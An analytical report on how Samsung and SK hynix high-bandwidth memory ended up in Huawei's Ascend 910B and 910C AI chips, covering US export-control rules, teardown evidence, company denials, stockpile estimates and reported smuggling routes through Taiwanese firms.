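# Samsung and SK hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend AI chips

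## High-bandwidth memory, the Ascend chips and the US export rules

Teardowns and press reports from 2024 and 2025 found that Huawei's Ascend AI chips contain high-bandwidth memory made by South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix. Both say they no longer supply Huawei, and since 2020 US rules have required a licence to sell Huawei any chips made with American technology.

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and electronics, designs the Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. The chips train and run AI models, as Nvidia's processors do in most of the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that tracks Chinese chip design, judged the Ascend chips to be among China's most advanced AI chips and probably the most widely deployed. Their logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, come from factories in mainland China and Taiwan. The memory beside those dies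 has its own supply chain, and the export rules classify it separately.

### How the memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM, the type of memory a laptop uses as its working memory. Each stack has four or eight thin memory dies on top of a base die, joined by vertical connections through the silicon. *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, a technical brief from Micron, the main American producer, gives a figure of about 5,000 connections per layer. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with wiring fine enough for 1,024 data lines per stack. An ordinary circuit board has room for about 384 lines per processor. In HBM2E, the generation used in the Ascend 910C, each line carries 3.2 gigabits per second, so one stack transfers about 410 gigabytes per second (GB/s) (1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8). A chip of GDDR6, the memory common on graphics cards,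 transfers 64 GB/s.

Micron sells each stack of high-bandwidth memory as a finished, tested part, and the customer hires an assembly firm to join it to a processor. A stack can therefore pass through several companies before it is attached to the processor.

An AI chip without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips for scientific computing, lists each logic die of the 910C at a peak of 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. At those rates, the die has to perform about 237 operations on every byte it fetches to stay fully busy. Generating text with a language model for a single user takes roughly one operation per byte of the model's weights. Serving many users at once raises that ratio, but the gap is wide enough that bandwidth often limits the speed.

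AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them, so operators cannot afford to have them wait for data 90 percent of the time, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominated the HBM market in 2024. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, had not shipped much HBM by September 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The research group Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's chip production.

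### Four stacks and eight

The Ascend 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. According to CSET's reading of those documents, most versions carry four 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, for a total of 64 gigabytes and a bandwidth of about 1,600 GB/s. One version, the 910B4, has two stacks and half the capacity. The first-generation Ascend 910, from 2019, also had four stacks, but they were the older and slower HBM2.

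The 910C joins two logic dies in one package. Technical papers often call it just "Ascend 910", which makes it easy to confuse with its predecessors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on one of Huawei's large AI systems, describes two identical dies that share eight memory stacks. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on a physics simulation run on dual-die Ascend hardware, gives 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second for the package, and *Ascend to Science* gives exactly half of each for one 910C die. Divided among eight stacks, the package totals come to 16 gigabytes and 400 gigabytes per second per stack, the same as in the 910B. A 910C therefore uses as much memory as two ordinary 910Bs.

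CSET reported earlier that Huawei had planned the 910C with 50 cores and then cut it to 24, making it no better than a 910B. But the CloudMatrix384 paper lists 24 cores on each of two dies, or 48 in total. The documents CSET read probably gave the core count for the whole package at first and later for a single die.

### The law before December 2024

Two sets of US restrictions affect this memory, one aimed at Huawei and one at China as a whole. They began more than four years apart.

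The Huawei restriction came first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive goods under its jurisdiction. In 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which extended the licence requirement to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The best-known effect was on logic dies. Huawei had to stop producing the first Ascend 910 at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, as CSET recounts. The rule applies equally to memory, because Samsung and SK hynix use American equipment to make all their chips, as CSIS notes. A Korean company therefore needed a US licence to sell HBM to Huawei in 2021 or 2023.

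Other Chinese buyers faced few restrictions on HBM. BIS restricted AI processors in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, but neither rule set a country-wide control on HBM. Some restrictions on particular users and uses did cover memory, but CSIS judged that their effect was too small to matter strategically. Chinese firms kept buying HBM in very large volumes.

The phrase "pre-control stockpile" is therefore easy to misread. Chinese buyers acquired this HBM before exporters had to obey the December 2024 controls, but after the restriction on Huawei was already in place. If Samsung sold stacks to some other Chinese company in mid-2024, the sale may well have been lawful, but it would not have entitled that company to pass them on to Huawei.

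Under the US export rules, a licence requirement can apply to a movement of goods inside China as well as to a shipment across the border. The rules define an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the example of a chipmaking tool that waits in a warehouse and then moves to the factory that was always going to use it. This is not a transfer, because the end use and end user stay the same. By contrast, a transfer does take place when a firm imports memory stacks for its own products and then sells them to Huawei. If Huawei was the intended user from the start, the export itself needed a licence.

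It is harder to say who in such a chain broke the law, because many of the requirements depend on what a party knew, and BIS counts "reason to know" as knowledge. A manufacturer with no reason for suspicion is in a different position from a distributor that placed the order on Huawei's behalf. Enforcement also depends on where a company is based. Writing about the chipmaking-equipment rules of December 2024, CSIS did not think the United States expected to enforce them successfully against Chinese firms operating in China. The rules put pressure on American companies and those based in allied countries, which have a great deal to lose.

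### The rule of 2 December 2024

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to the memory itself, saying that China's own AI chips "rely upon imported HBM" and that restricting the memory would slow their production.

The rule adds entry 3A090.c to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise get round the limit cheaply by using more, smaller stacks. BIS also said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Any DRAM above that density counts, whether or not it follows the industry's published HBM standards.

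A seller needs a licence to send such memory to China, Macau or any other country in the same group, which includes Russia and Iran. Transfers within those countries also need a licence, as do sales elsewhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Another version of the foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to foreign-made HBM. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, unless the recipient in China belongs to a company from outside the restricted group, in which case there is a presumption of approval.

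The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM entry until 31 December. Sales to unlisted Chinese buyers during those four weeks did not breach the rule, and Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped heavily in that period. Sales to Huawei already needed a licence, so the grace period did not affect them.

BIS also wrote an exception for less capable memory. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a company based in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries, South Korea included, may ship stacks without applying for a licence if their density is below 3.3. The conditions are strict:

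- The buyer must be the designer of the chip that will contain the memory, must buy directly, and must not be "otherwise prohibited" from receiving it. Distributors are out.
- The stacks must go straight to the packaging site, and that site may not be a facility in China that also produces advanced chips.
- An American or allied packaging site has to confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent stops further shipments until the exporter resolves it, and if that proves impossible the exporter has 60 days from finding it to report to BIS.
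- The finished chip must, with a narrow allowance for some multinational supply chains, stay under the performance limits that 3A090 sets for processors.

Huawei does not meet the first condition, and the Ascend 910C would not meet the last. The main limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The 910C's two dies each perform 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total of about 12,100.

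BIS separately extended a temporary general licence to HBM, mostly to benefit multinational companies that assemble or test products in China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide to the rule, *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, gives the licence's expiry date as 31 December 2026.

### Does the rule cover HBM2E?

Published accounts disagree on whether the US export rule covers HBM2E, which determines whether anyone could lawfully sell the memory found in the 910C to a Chinese buyer in 2025. CSIS wrote that the rule allows exports of HBM2, subject to checks on the user, and prohibits HBM2E and everything newer. Patel and colleagues wrote that it controls "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would leave HBM2E uncontrolled.

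The density is bandwidth divided by area. Shilov (2018) reports in *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance* that HBM2 originally ran at 2 gigabits per second on each of 1,024 lines, or 256 GB/s in total, and later at 2.4 gigabits per second, or 307 GB/s. Slides that Kevin Tran of SK hynix prepared for the Hot Chips conference give the size of the HBM2 stack as 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or about 92 square millimetres. Micron's HBM2E stack measures at most 11 by 10 millimetres. For SK hynix's HBM2E, the technology site ServeTheHome reports 460 GB/s and a package of about the same size.

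| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, original speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 | 92 | 3.34 |
| HBM2E, Micron | 410 | 110 | 3.7 |
| HBM2E, SK hynix | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |

All four stacks exceed 2 GB/s per mm², so each needs a licence or an exception. Only the original HBM2 is clearly below the exception's limit of 3.3. The faster HBM2 is about one percent over, so a slightly larger package would bring it under the limit. Both HBM2E stacks are well over.

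CSIS is therefore right about HBM2E, but it says the country-wide control begins at 3.3. The control begins at 2, and 3.3 is the ceiling of the exception. CSIS took its classification of the memory generations from The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, which assumed areas of 100 to 125 square millimetres and calculated 3.1 for HBM2 and between 3.7 and 4.6 for HBM2E. The SemiAnalysis wording does not fit the rule. A Samsung HBM2E stack running at 410 GB/s would need an area of 205 square millimetres, nearly twice Micron's, to fall outside the entry. To fall below the exception's ceiling, it would need more than 124 square millimetres, about 13 percent above Micron's maximum. That is less implausible, but the exception would still exclude Huawei and any distributor buying for it.

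After 31 December 2024, a company could not justify shipping loose HBM2E stacks to China by arguing that the memory was an older type.

### Memory that arrives attached to a processor

The new entry excludes co-packaged chips that contain both HBM and logic if the "dominant function" of the whole is processing. An HBM stack joined only to a control interface still counts as memory. BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM traded on its own, and that once the memory is inside a larger product, the controls on that product are enough.

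The limits on processors in paragraphs a and b of the same entry cover powerful AI chips with HBM on board, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. The rules leave a gap for packages that pair good memory with a weak processor. Both paragraphs start at a total processing performance of 1,600, equivalent to 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about a quarter of what one 910C die can do. A package below that level falls outside them, and if its dominant function is processing, it falls outside the memory control as well. The note sets no numerical test for "dominant function". It also leaves unclear how to treat a package whose logic hardly works, which matters for one of the reported routes to Huawei.

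ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes how BIS tightened the rules for companies that manufacture and package chips in January 2025. When a foundry or packaging firm exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, BIS now presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. The exporter can rebut this if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance. It can also do so if the company that packages the chip, either the foundry itself outside China or an approved packaging firm, attests that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, while for those with HBM it stays at 30 billion.

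The exclusion for co-packaged chips remained in place after this change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published that February, reprints the whole entry with the exclusion unchanged. The new presumption does make it harder to export a modern logic die with HBM attached and claim that it is not restricted. BIS's rules also let a designer outside the approved list vouch for its chips after 13 April 2026 only if it has applied to join the list, and then for no more than 180 days. The presumption does not apply to logic dies made on older, coarser processes, so these measures do not affect packages built around them.

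## What the teardowns found and what the companies said

An Ascend chip's specifications are enough to identify the generation of its memory, but not the memory's manufacturer. CSET could match the bandwidth per stack to HBM2 in the first Ascend 910 and to HBM2E in the 910B, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have all sold HBM2E fast enough for the 910B. Somebody had to take a chip apart to find out whose stacks Huawei used.

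### How a laboratory identifies a stack

The laboratory in this case was TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa that dismantles electronics and sells its analyses to subscribers. Its public summaries for other products show its usual procedure. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, analysts removed a Micron stack from an Nvidia AI system and examined it using X-rays, cross-sections, an electron microscope and delayering (stripping the chip one layer at a time).

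The X-ray comes first because it leaves the part intact. It shows how many dies the stack has and where the connections run. The analysts then cut through the stack and photograph the cut face under the electron microscope. On the Micron part they counted twelve memory dies above a base die. They also recorded the spacing of the connections, the bonding materials, the filler between the dies and how Micron cut the dies from the wafer. Makers differ in these choices and change them between generations. For example, TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports that Samsung made its HBM3E dies thinner than its HBM3 dies so that it could stack twelve.

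Delayering then exposes the circuits. Memory dies from two companies can have visibly different layouts even if their capacity and speed are the same, and makers commonly leave a name or part code in the metal. A forged label on the outside of a stack would not change the layout or the markings inside.

The analysts also need a known part for comparison. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers a Samsung die found in an Intel server processor, with optical, X-ray and electron-microscope images and a summary of the die's functional blocks. Each die holds 16 gigabits, so eight of them make a 16-gigabyte stack, the size used in the 910B and 910C. TechInsights is also familiar with SK hynix's memory, which it identified in Nvidia's B200 in April 2025, although that memory was HBM3E, a later generation than the Ascend's.

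Photographs of the processor alone are a poor guide to the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* covered independent die photographs that clearly showed fewer cores on the 910B than on the first 910. The article also gave the first 910's memory as HBM2E, which was probably one generation too new. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* lists HBM2 interfaces on that processor, which agrees with CSET.

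### The 910B: one teardown and one anonymous source

Combining two news reports from 2024 can suggest a finding that nobody made. In August, Reuters reported that Huawei was using Samsung HBM2E in its advanced Ascend chip, in a story that Dawn ran as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Reuters did not name the model, but the 910B was the one on sale. The story had three unnamed sources, and Reuters attributed this claim to one of them. It described all three as familiar with China's interest in HBM, and nothing in the story suggests that any of them had looked inside a chip.

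In October, Bloomberg reported in *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's accelerators and found a 910B whose logic die TSMC had manufactured. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the work, who asked for anonymity because TechInsights' report was not public.

TechInsights may well know whose memory was in that 910B. It has since said it completed analyses of the chip's packaging, package and die in 2024, and it would be hard to study the package without seeing the memory stacks. But TechInsights did not name a memory maker in its announcement. The public claim about Samsung memory in 2024 therefore came from one anonymous person, and that year's laboratory finding was about TSMC.

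### The 910C: two samples

The evidence for the 910C is better. On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its initial analyses of the chip and released them to early-access subscribers. It again named no suppliers in the announcement, but it did name them in a statement that Bloomberg reported on 3 October in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. It had also found HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix in different samples.

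One package probably had Samsung memory and the other SK hynix memory. If so, Huawei can build the same product with either company's stacks, and it had obtained some of both. Only subscribers can see the analysis and its images. Still, this laboratory routinely distinguishes between large manufacturers' memory, and neither Korean company disputed the result.

Two samples give very little information about each supplier's share. Suppose that every 910C contained memory from one of the two firms and that TechInsights drew its samples at random. If Samsung had supplied the memory for 90 percent of the chips, there would be an 18 percent chance of finding one sample with each firm's memory (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). That chance would drop below 5 percent only if Samsung's share were below about 3 percent or above about 97 percent. The samples also do little to rule out a third supplier. If a tenth of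 all 910Cs had Chinese memory, there would be an 81 percent chance that neither of two random samples contained it.

The logic dies illustrate the same problem. TechInsights found TSMC dies in its samples, but Patel and colleagues count dies from both TSMC and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in Huawei's 2025 output. If their count is right, the samples missed one of the two sources. The samples were probably not random either, since a laboratory examines whatever chips it can get, and those may come from a single batch.

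### The replies

In August 2024, Samsung and SK hynix declined to comment to Reuters, and Huawei did not respond. After the 910C teardown, Bloomberg got statements from all three suppliers. Huawei again did not respond, this time during a week-long public holiday in China, so its silence is hard to interpret.

SK hynix said that it "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020" and that it was committed to complying with US export rules. In this statement, the company denied direct sales to Huawei since 2020, but it did not address sales to other companies or deny that the stacks in the 910C are SK hynix products.

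Samsung's statement is looser. The company said it "continues to strictly comply" with the US rules and has no "business relationships with entities outlined in the regulations". Those entities include Huawei but not Chinese chip designers or distributors that were not on the list, and Samsung could sell HBM to many such firms until the end of 2024. The statement is also in the present tense and gives no date for when Samsung stopped doing business with Huawei.

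Both companies have kept to these positions. In November 2026 they told the technology publication The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

Unlike the memory makers, TSMC discussed the part itself, saying that the 910C appeared to use the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "and not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". It also said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Both statements can be true, because an intermediary, Sophgo, ordered the dies without disclosing that it would resell them to Huawei. The denials from Samsung and SK hynix could also be accurate if Huawei got their memory through intermediaries, but that would not show how hard the two companies had tried to find out where their products were going.

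TSMC said that "shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then", referring to October 2024, which means it was making the die for years after the restrictions. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* wrongly reports that TSMC traced the dies to wafers produced before September 2020. TSMC's quoted words contain no such claim. If GMX's version were right, Huawei would have made the 910C from stock it bought legally before the restrictions.

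### Could the memory date from before the 2020 restrictions?

The most innocent explanation for the memory would be old stock, as HBM2E existed before the restrictions took full effect. Samsung announced its version in February 2020 and planned volume production for the first half of that year, and SK hynix announced the start of mass production on 2 July. If the cut-off for memory was also mid-September, the date TSMC gives for its last supplies, SK hynix had about eleven weeks to sell mass-produced HBM2E directly to Huawei. Samsung had at most seven months, and probably less.

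That left little time to supply the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 653,000 of these chips, which would need 5.2 million stacks at eight per chip. Supplying them in the 32 weeks between Samsung's announcement and the cut-off would have meant shipping more than 160,000 stacks a week to a single customer, when both makers were only just introducing the product.

Huawei also had little immediate use for HBM2E. Its AI chip in 2020 still used HBM2, and CSET thinks it unlikely that Huawei marketed the 910B, its first Ascend with HBM2E, to outside customers before early 2023. Huawei could have bought some stacks in advance for a design still in development, and it had good reason to stockpile parts before the restrictions took effect. Such a purchase might explain the sixteen stacks in TechInsights' two samples, but it can't plausibly explain the memory in more than a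 small part of the 910Cs that Huawei shipped.

So if the two samples are at all typical, most of the memory must have left Samsung and SK hynix after 2020. The only firm limits on when the stacks TechInsights examined left the factory are the launch of HBM2E in 2020 and the announcement of August 2025, by which time the laboratory had the finished chips. Both the restriction on Huawei and the country-wide control on HBM took effect between those dates. A stack that left the factory in 2022 would look much the same in cross-section as one that left in February 2025, but the later one could not lawfully have gone to any Chinese buyer without a licence or an exception.

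Chip packages often carry a code for the year and week of production, which would help date the 910C's memory. The industry standard for HBM also provides for an electronic record in each stack of its maker, year and week of manufacture, and serial number, but a laboratory can read it only if the stack still works. Neither TechInsights' announcement nor Bloomberg's report gives a date code or part number for the memory, and Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the stacks.

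Even a date would not identify the seller. For that, an investigator would need the manufacturer's sales records, matched to serial numbers or production lots, and the records of each later owner. The hardware could help establish the route in one situation, where somebody had removed a stack from another package before Huawei used it and the heat and old solder had left traces. The public accounts of the 910C contain no mention of such traces or of whether TechInsights looked for them.

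### No teardown yet of the newer chips

The physical evidence covers chips only up to the 910C. No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, Huawei's AI chip for 2026, at least in English. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the production estimates by Patel and colleagues, opened a teardown laboratory in 2026, but its first subject was a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.

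For one version of that chip, the 950PR, Epoch AI had to rely on Huawei's specifications and a purported photograph. The photograph shows what seem to be memory modules above and below the two compute dies, too far from them to be HBM. The stated bandwidth is also half that of the 910C. Epoch AI concluded that the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory, possibly from CXMT. The inference about the type of memory is reasonable, but a photograph of the package from above can't confirm who made the memory.

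The 950DT, which has much faster memory, is the more important version to tear down. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, at a time when no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume. Huawei's name on a stack does not reveal who made the memory dies inside. TechInsights could identify the maker from any sample it obtained, whether the dies came from CXMT, Samsung, SK hynix or a company not yet connected with Huawei.

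## How the memory may have reached Huawei

The public evidence on how Samsung and SK hynix memory reached Huawei consists of anonymous interviews, one research firm's estimates and the accounts of two Taiwanese companies. It points to stockpiling before the December 2024 controls, shipments of memory attached to cheap processors in early 2025, and smuggling that was still going on in November 2026. All three may have happened, but probably on very different scales.

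### Buying before the deadline

In August 2024, four months before the HBM rule, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and several Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected new US curbs. They had stepped up their buying early that year, according to the story as published by The Jakarta Post, and one of the sources said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Other buyers included Tencent, satellite manufacturers and the chip-design start-up Haawking. Most of them wanted HBM2E, the generation TechInsights later found in the 910C.

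The sources also explained why Chinese buyers went to Samsung. Micron had refrained from selling HBM to China since 2023. SK hynix was concentrating on newer generations and had sold out its HBM for 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips and sold instead to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. This account explains the Samsung memory well, but the SK hynix memory in the 910C is harder to explain. It may have come from earlier purchases or from resellers.

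The number of stacks can't be calculated from a share of revenue alone, and Reuters' sources thought the volume was hard to estimate. HBM2E was older and presumably cheaper than the HBM Samsung sold elsewhere, so China's share of the stacks was probably above 30 percent. It is also unclear how much of this memory went to Huawei. Baidu designs its own AI chips, and most of the other buyers could still buy HBM legally in 2024.

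The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* describes an early 2025 report with a narrower timeline, in which Huawei learned of the planned HBM controls in August 2024 and bought memory, mostly Samsung's, until the controls came in December. This is hard to reconcile with Samsung's statement unless other Chinese companies placed the orders.

### The estimate of 13 million stacks

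The best-known estimate of the stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis, which has published two versions of it. In April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks "before any HBM bans", with Samsung as the main supplier. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that China as a whole had procured 13 million, with 11.4 million provided directly by Samsung and 1.6 million from "other providers and methods of shipment".

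The stated owner of the memory changed from Huawei in April to China in September. The September total also seems to include memory that arrived by irregular routes, while the April total covered only purchases before the ban. The number stayed the same despite both changes, so it is best treated as a rough total. Neither article explains how the firm counted the stacks.

Later writers have repeated the estimate in ways that make it look better supported than it is. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) says that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung, plus 7 million in the last month before the deadline. The total is 13 million, but under the September breakdown only 4.4 million of the first 6 million came from Samsung, and SemiAnalysis did not divide the stacks by buyer. Grunewald and Akula probably took the total from SemiAnalysis and the buyers' names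 from Reuters, so their article does not count as a second estimate.

### Seven million stacks in a month, or in a quarter?

The largest part of the estimate is also the least clear. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the "1-month gap" between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. They then say that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", and that these exports made up most of China's HBM. Seven million is 54 percent of the estimated 13 million, so both passages seem to describe the same shipments.

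Shipping 7 million stacks in that 29-day gap would require about 240,000 a day, compared with 76,000 a day over the whole fourth quarter.

Seven million stacks of eight dies contain 56 million memory dies. If each die is nearly as large as the finished stack, about 110 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 580 of them. Samsung would have needed almost 100,000 wafers even if every die worked. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's entire capacity at just over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025. Samsung is a much larger manufacturer than CXMT and could plausibly have used 32,000 wafers a month on HBM2E for a quarter. It could not have made 7 million stacks from scratch in December, because DRAM takes months to manufacture and stack. To ship that many in four weeks, Samsung would have needed a very large inventory.

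Korean trade figures are too broad to settle the question. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. The Chinese chip-industry news service Laoyaoba reports that South Korea exported $13.7 billion of semiconductors to China in the first quarter of 2025, 23.5 percent less than a year earlier. Those figures imply monthly exports of about $4.6 billion in early 2025 and $6 billion in early 2024. A billion dollars of HBM would have been about a fifth of an ordinary month's exports, but only 6 or 7 percent of a quarter's, which normal swings in memory prices could hide. The drop in early 2025 is consistent with an earlier rush to beat the deadline, but it covers every kind of chip and is measured against early 2024, not the months of the alleged rush.

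The quarterly reading is more likely because buyers had expected the controls since the summer and because it requires much less of Samsung's factories. If it is right, much of the memory left before BIS announced anything, so a rule that took full effect immediately would have stopped less of it than the phrase "1-month gap" suggests. Confirming this would require Samsung's shipment data by customer, which is not public.

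### CoAsia, Faraday and the cheap processor

In the April article, Patel and colleagues also alleged that memory reached China after the deadline. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, which they called Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips to order. By their account, Faraday had the packaging firm SPIL combine the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre processor, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the packages were designed to come apart easily.

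The article's evidence is CoAsia's revenue, which it says "exploded" just after the controls took effect. It does not name a Chinese buyer. The allegation appears in a passage about Huawei's access to memory, but the article gives no evidence that these stacks went to Huawei.

In April they called the shipments "technically allowed" because of the exclusion for co-packaged chips, but by September they were calling the same trade smuggling. If the buyer intends to throw away the processor, it is difficult to argue that processing is the package's dominant function.

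Faraday responded on 17 April 2025, the day after the article appeared. It denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering". TechRadar includes no response to this allegation from CoAsia, SPIL or Samsung.

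Wang's technical claim, if true, would disprove the whole allegation. It is probably too strong, since people in the trade later described workshops that recover the memory, though they often damage it. Faraday's other denials do not depend on Wang's claim. A design company may not know what its customer does with a package or who buys it next.

### What the companies' accounts show

Both companies are publicly traded, so anyone can check whether their revenue is consistent with this account. In the table below, CoAsia's figures come from Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2025), Stock Analysis' 2026 page on the company and the investor site Simply Wall St. Faraday's figures come from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and Faraday's third-quarter results (2025). Some entries are calculated from growth rates or annual totals.

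| Period | CoAsia revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 46.5% |
| Q4 2024 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 42.8% |
| Q1 2025 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 20.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 12.3 for Q2 and Q3 together | 4.5 | – |
| Q3 2025 | see Q2 | 3.2 | 33.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.8 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 10.2 | – | – |

In the first quarter in which the HBM controls applied, CoAsia's revenue more than doubled and Faraday's rose two and a half times.

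Faraday's revenue rose by about NT$4.5 billion between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but its gross profit rose by only NT$0.24 billion, so almost all the new revenue went to cover the cost of what it sold. A company that buys an expensive component and resells it inside a simple package would have accounts like these. According to Quartr, high-performance computing and AI made up 78 percent of Faraday's mass-production revenue in the first quarter of 2025.

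The changes in Faraday's business may also have innocent explanations. In October 2024 Faraday announced that an advanced packaging project with Kiwimoore, a company that makes connections between chips, had entered mass production. Such a project could also involve expensive parts from other suppliers and low margins. The accounts show that the timing and nature of the changes fit the allegation, but they don't show what was in the packages or who received them.

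CoAsia's revenue rose by about NT$7.7 billion (some $235 million) from one quarter to the next. If the whole increase came from HBM at $143 a stack, CoAsia sold about 1.6 million extra stacks. Faraday's additional costs of about NT$4.2 billion would cover about 900,000 stacks at that price. Both estimates are upper limits for the quarter, since Grunewald and Akula's price is a minimum and the companies surely had other business. Even so, the larger estimate is less than 25% of the 7 million stacks that Samsung allegedly shipped before the deadline.

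Those 7 million stacks can't have gone through CoAsia as ordinary sales. They would have brought in more than $1 billion, or about NT$32 billion, which exceeds CoAsia's total 2024 revenue of NT$28.2 billion. Stock Analysis reports that its fourth-quarter revenue rose only 7.9 percent from a year earlier. This fits the September claim that Samsung supplied China directly better than it fits the April description of CoAsia as Samsung's sole distributor there.

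By September, Patel and colleagues believed that the trade had stopped because they had exposed it, first privately in late January and then in public. They cited revenue that had returned to normal, which later accounts support. CoAsia's revenue averaged about NT$6.1 billion in the second and third quarters, less than before the jump, and Faraday's third-quarter revenue was close to its level in late 2024. These figures don't show why the business ended or whether somebody else took it over. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that smuggled HBM could also come from other sources.

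CoAsia's revenue rose again in early 2026, to NT$10.2 billion, but this is weak evidence that the trade resumed. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM prices rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and a memory distributor's revenue rises with prices even if it sells the same number of chips.

### The smuggling reports of November 2026

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula described the Taiwanese route as contained, based on SemiAnalysis's judgement, but thought others would probably try something similar. Nine months later, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that an almost identical method had begun to spread.

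The publication spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, according to Stan. One smuggler runs a chip-design company whose processors are too weak for any data centre to want, but designing them gives the company a reason to order HBM. Packaging firms outside mainland China attach the memory to the processors, the packages travel through Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and workshops on the mainland remove the memory stacks, many of which warp or crack.

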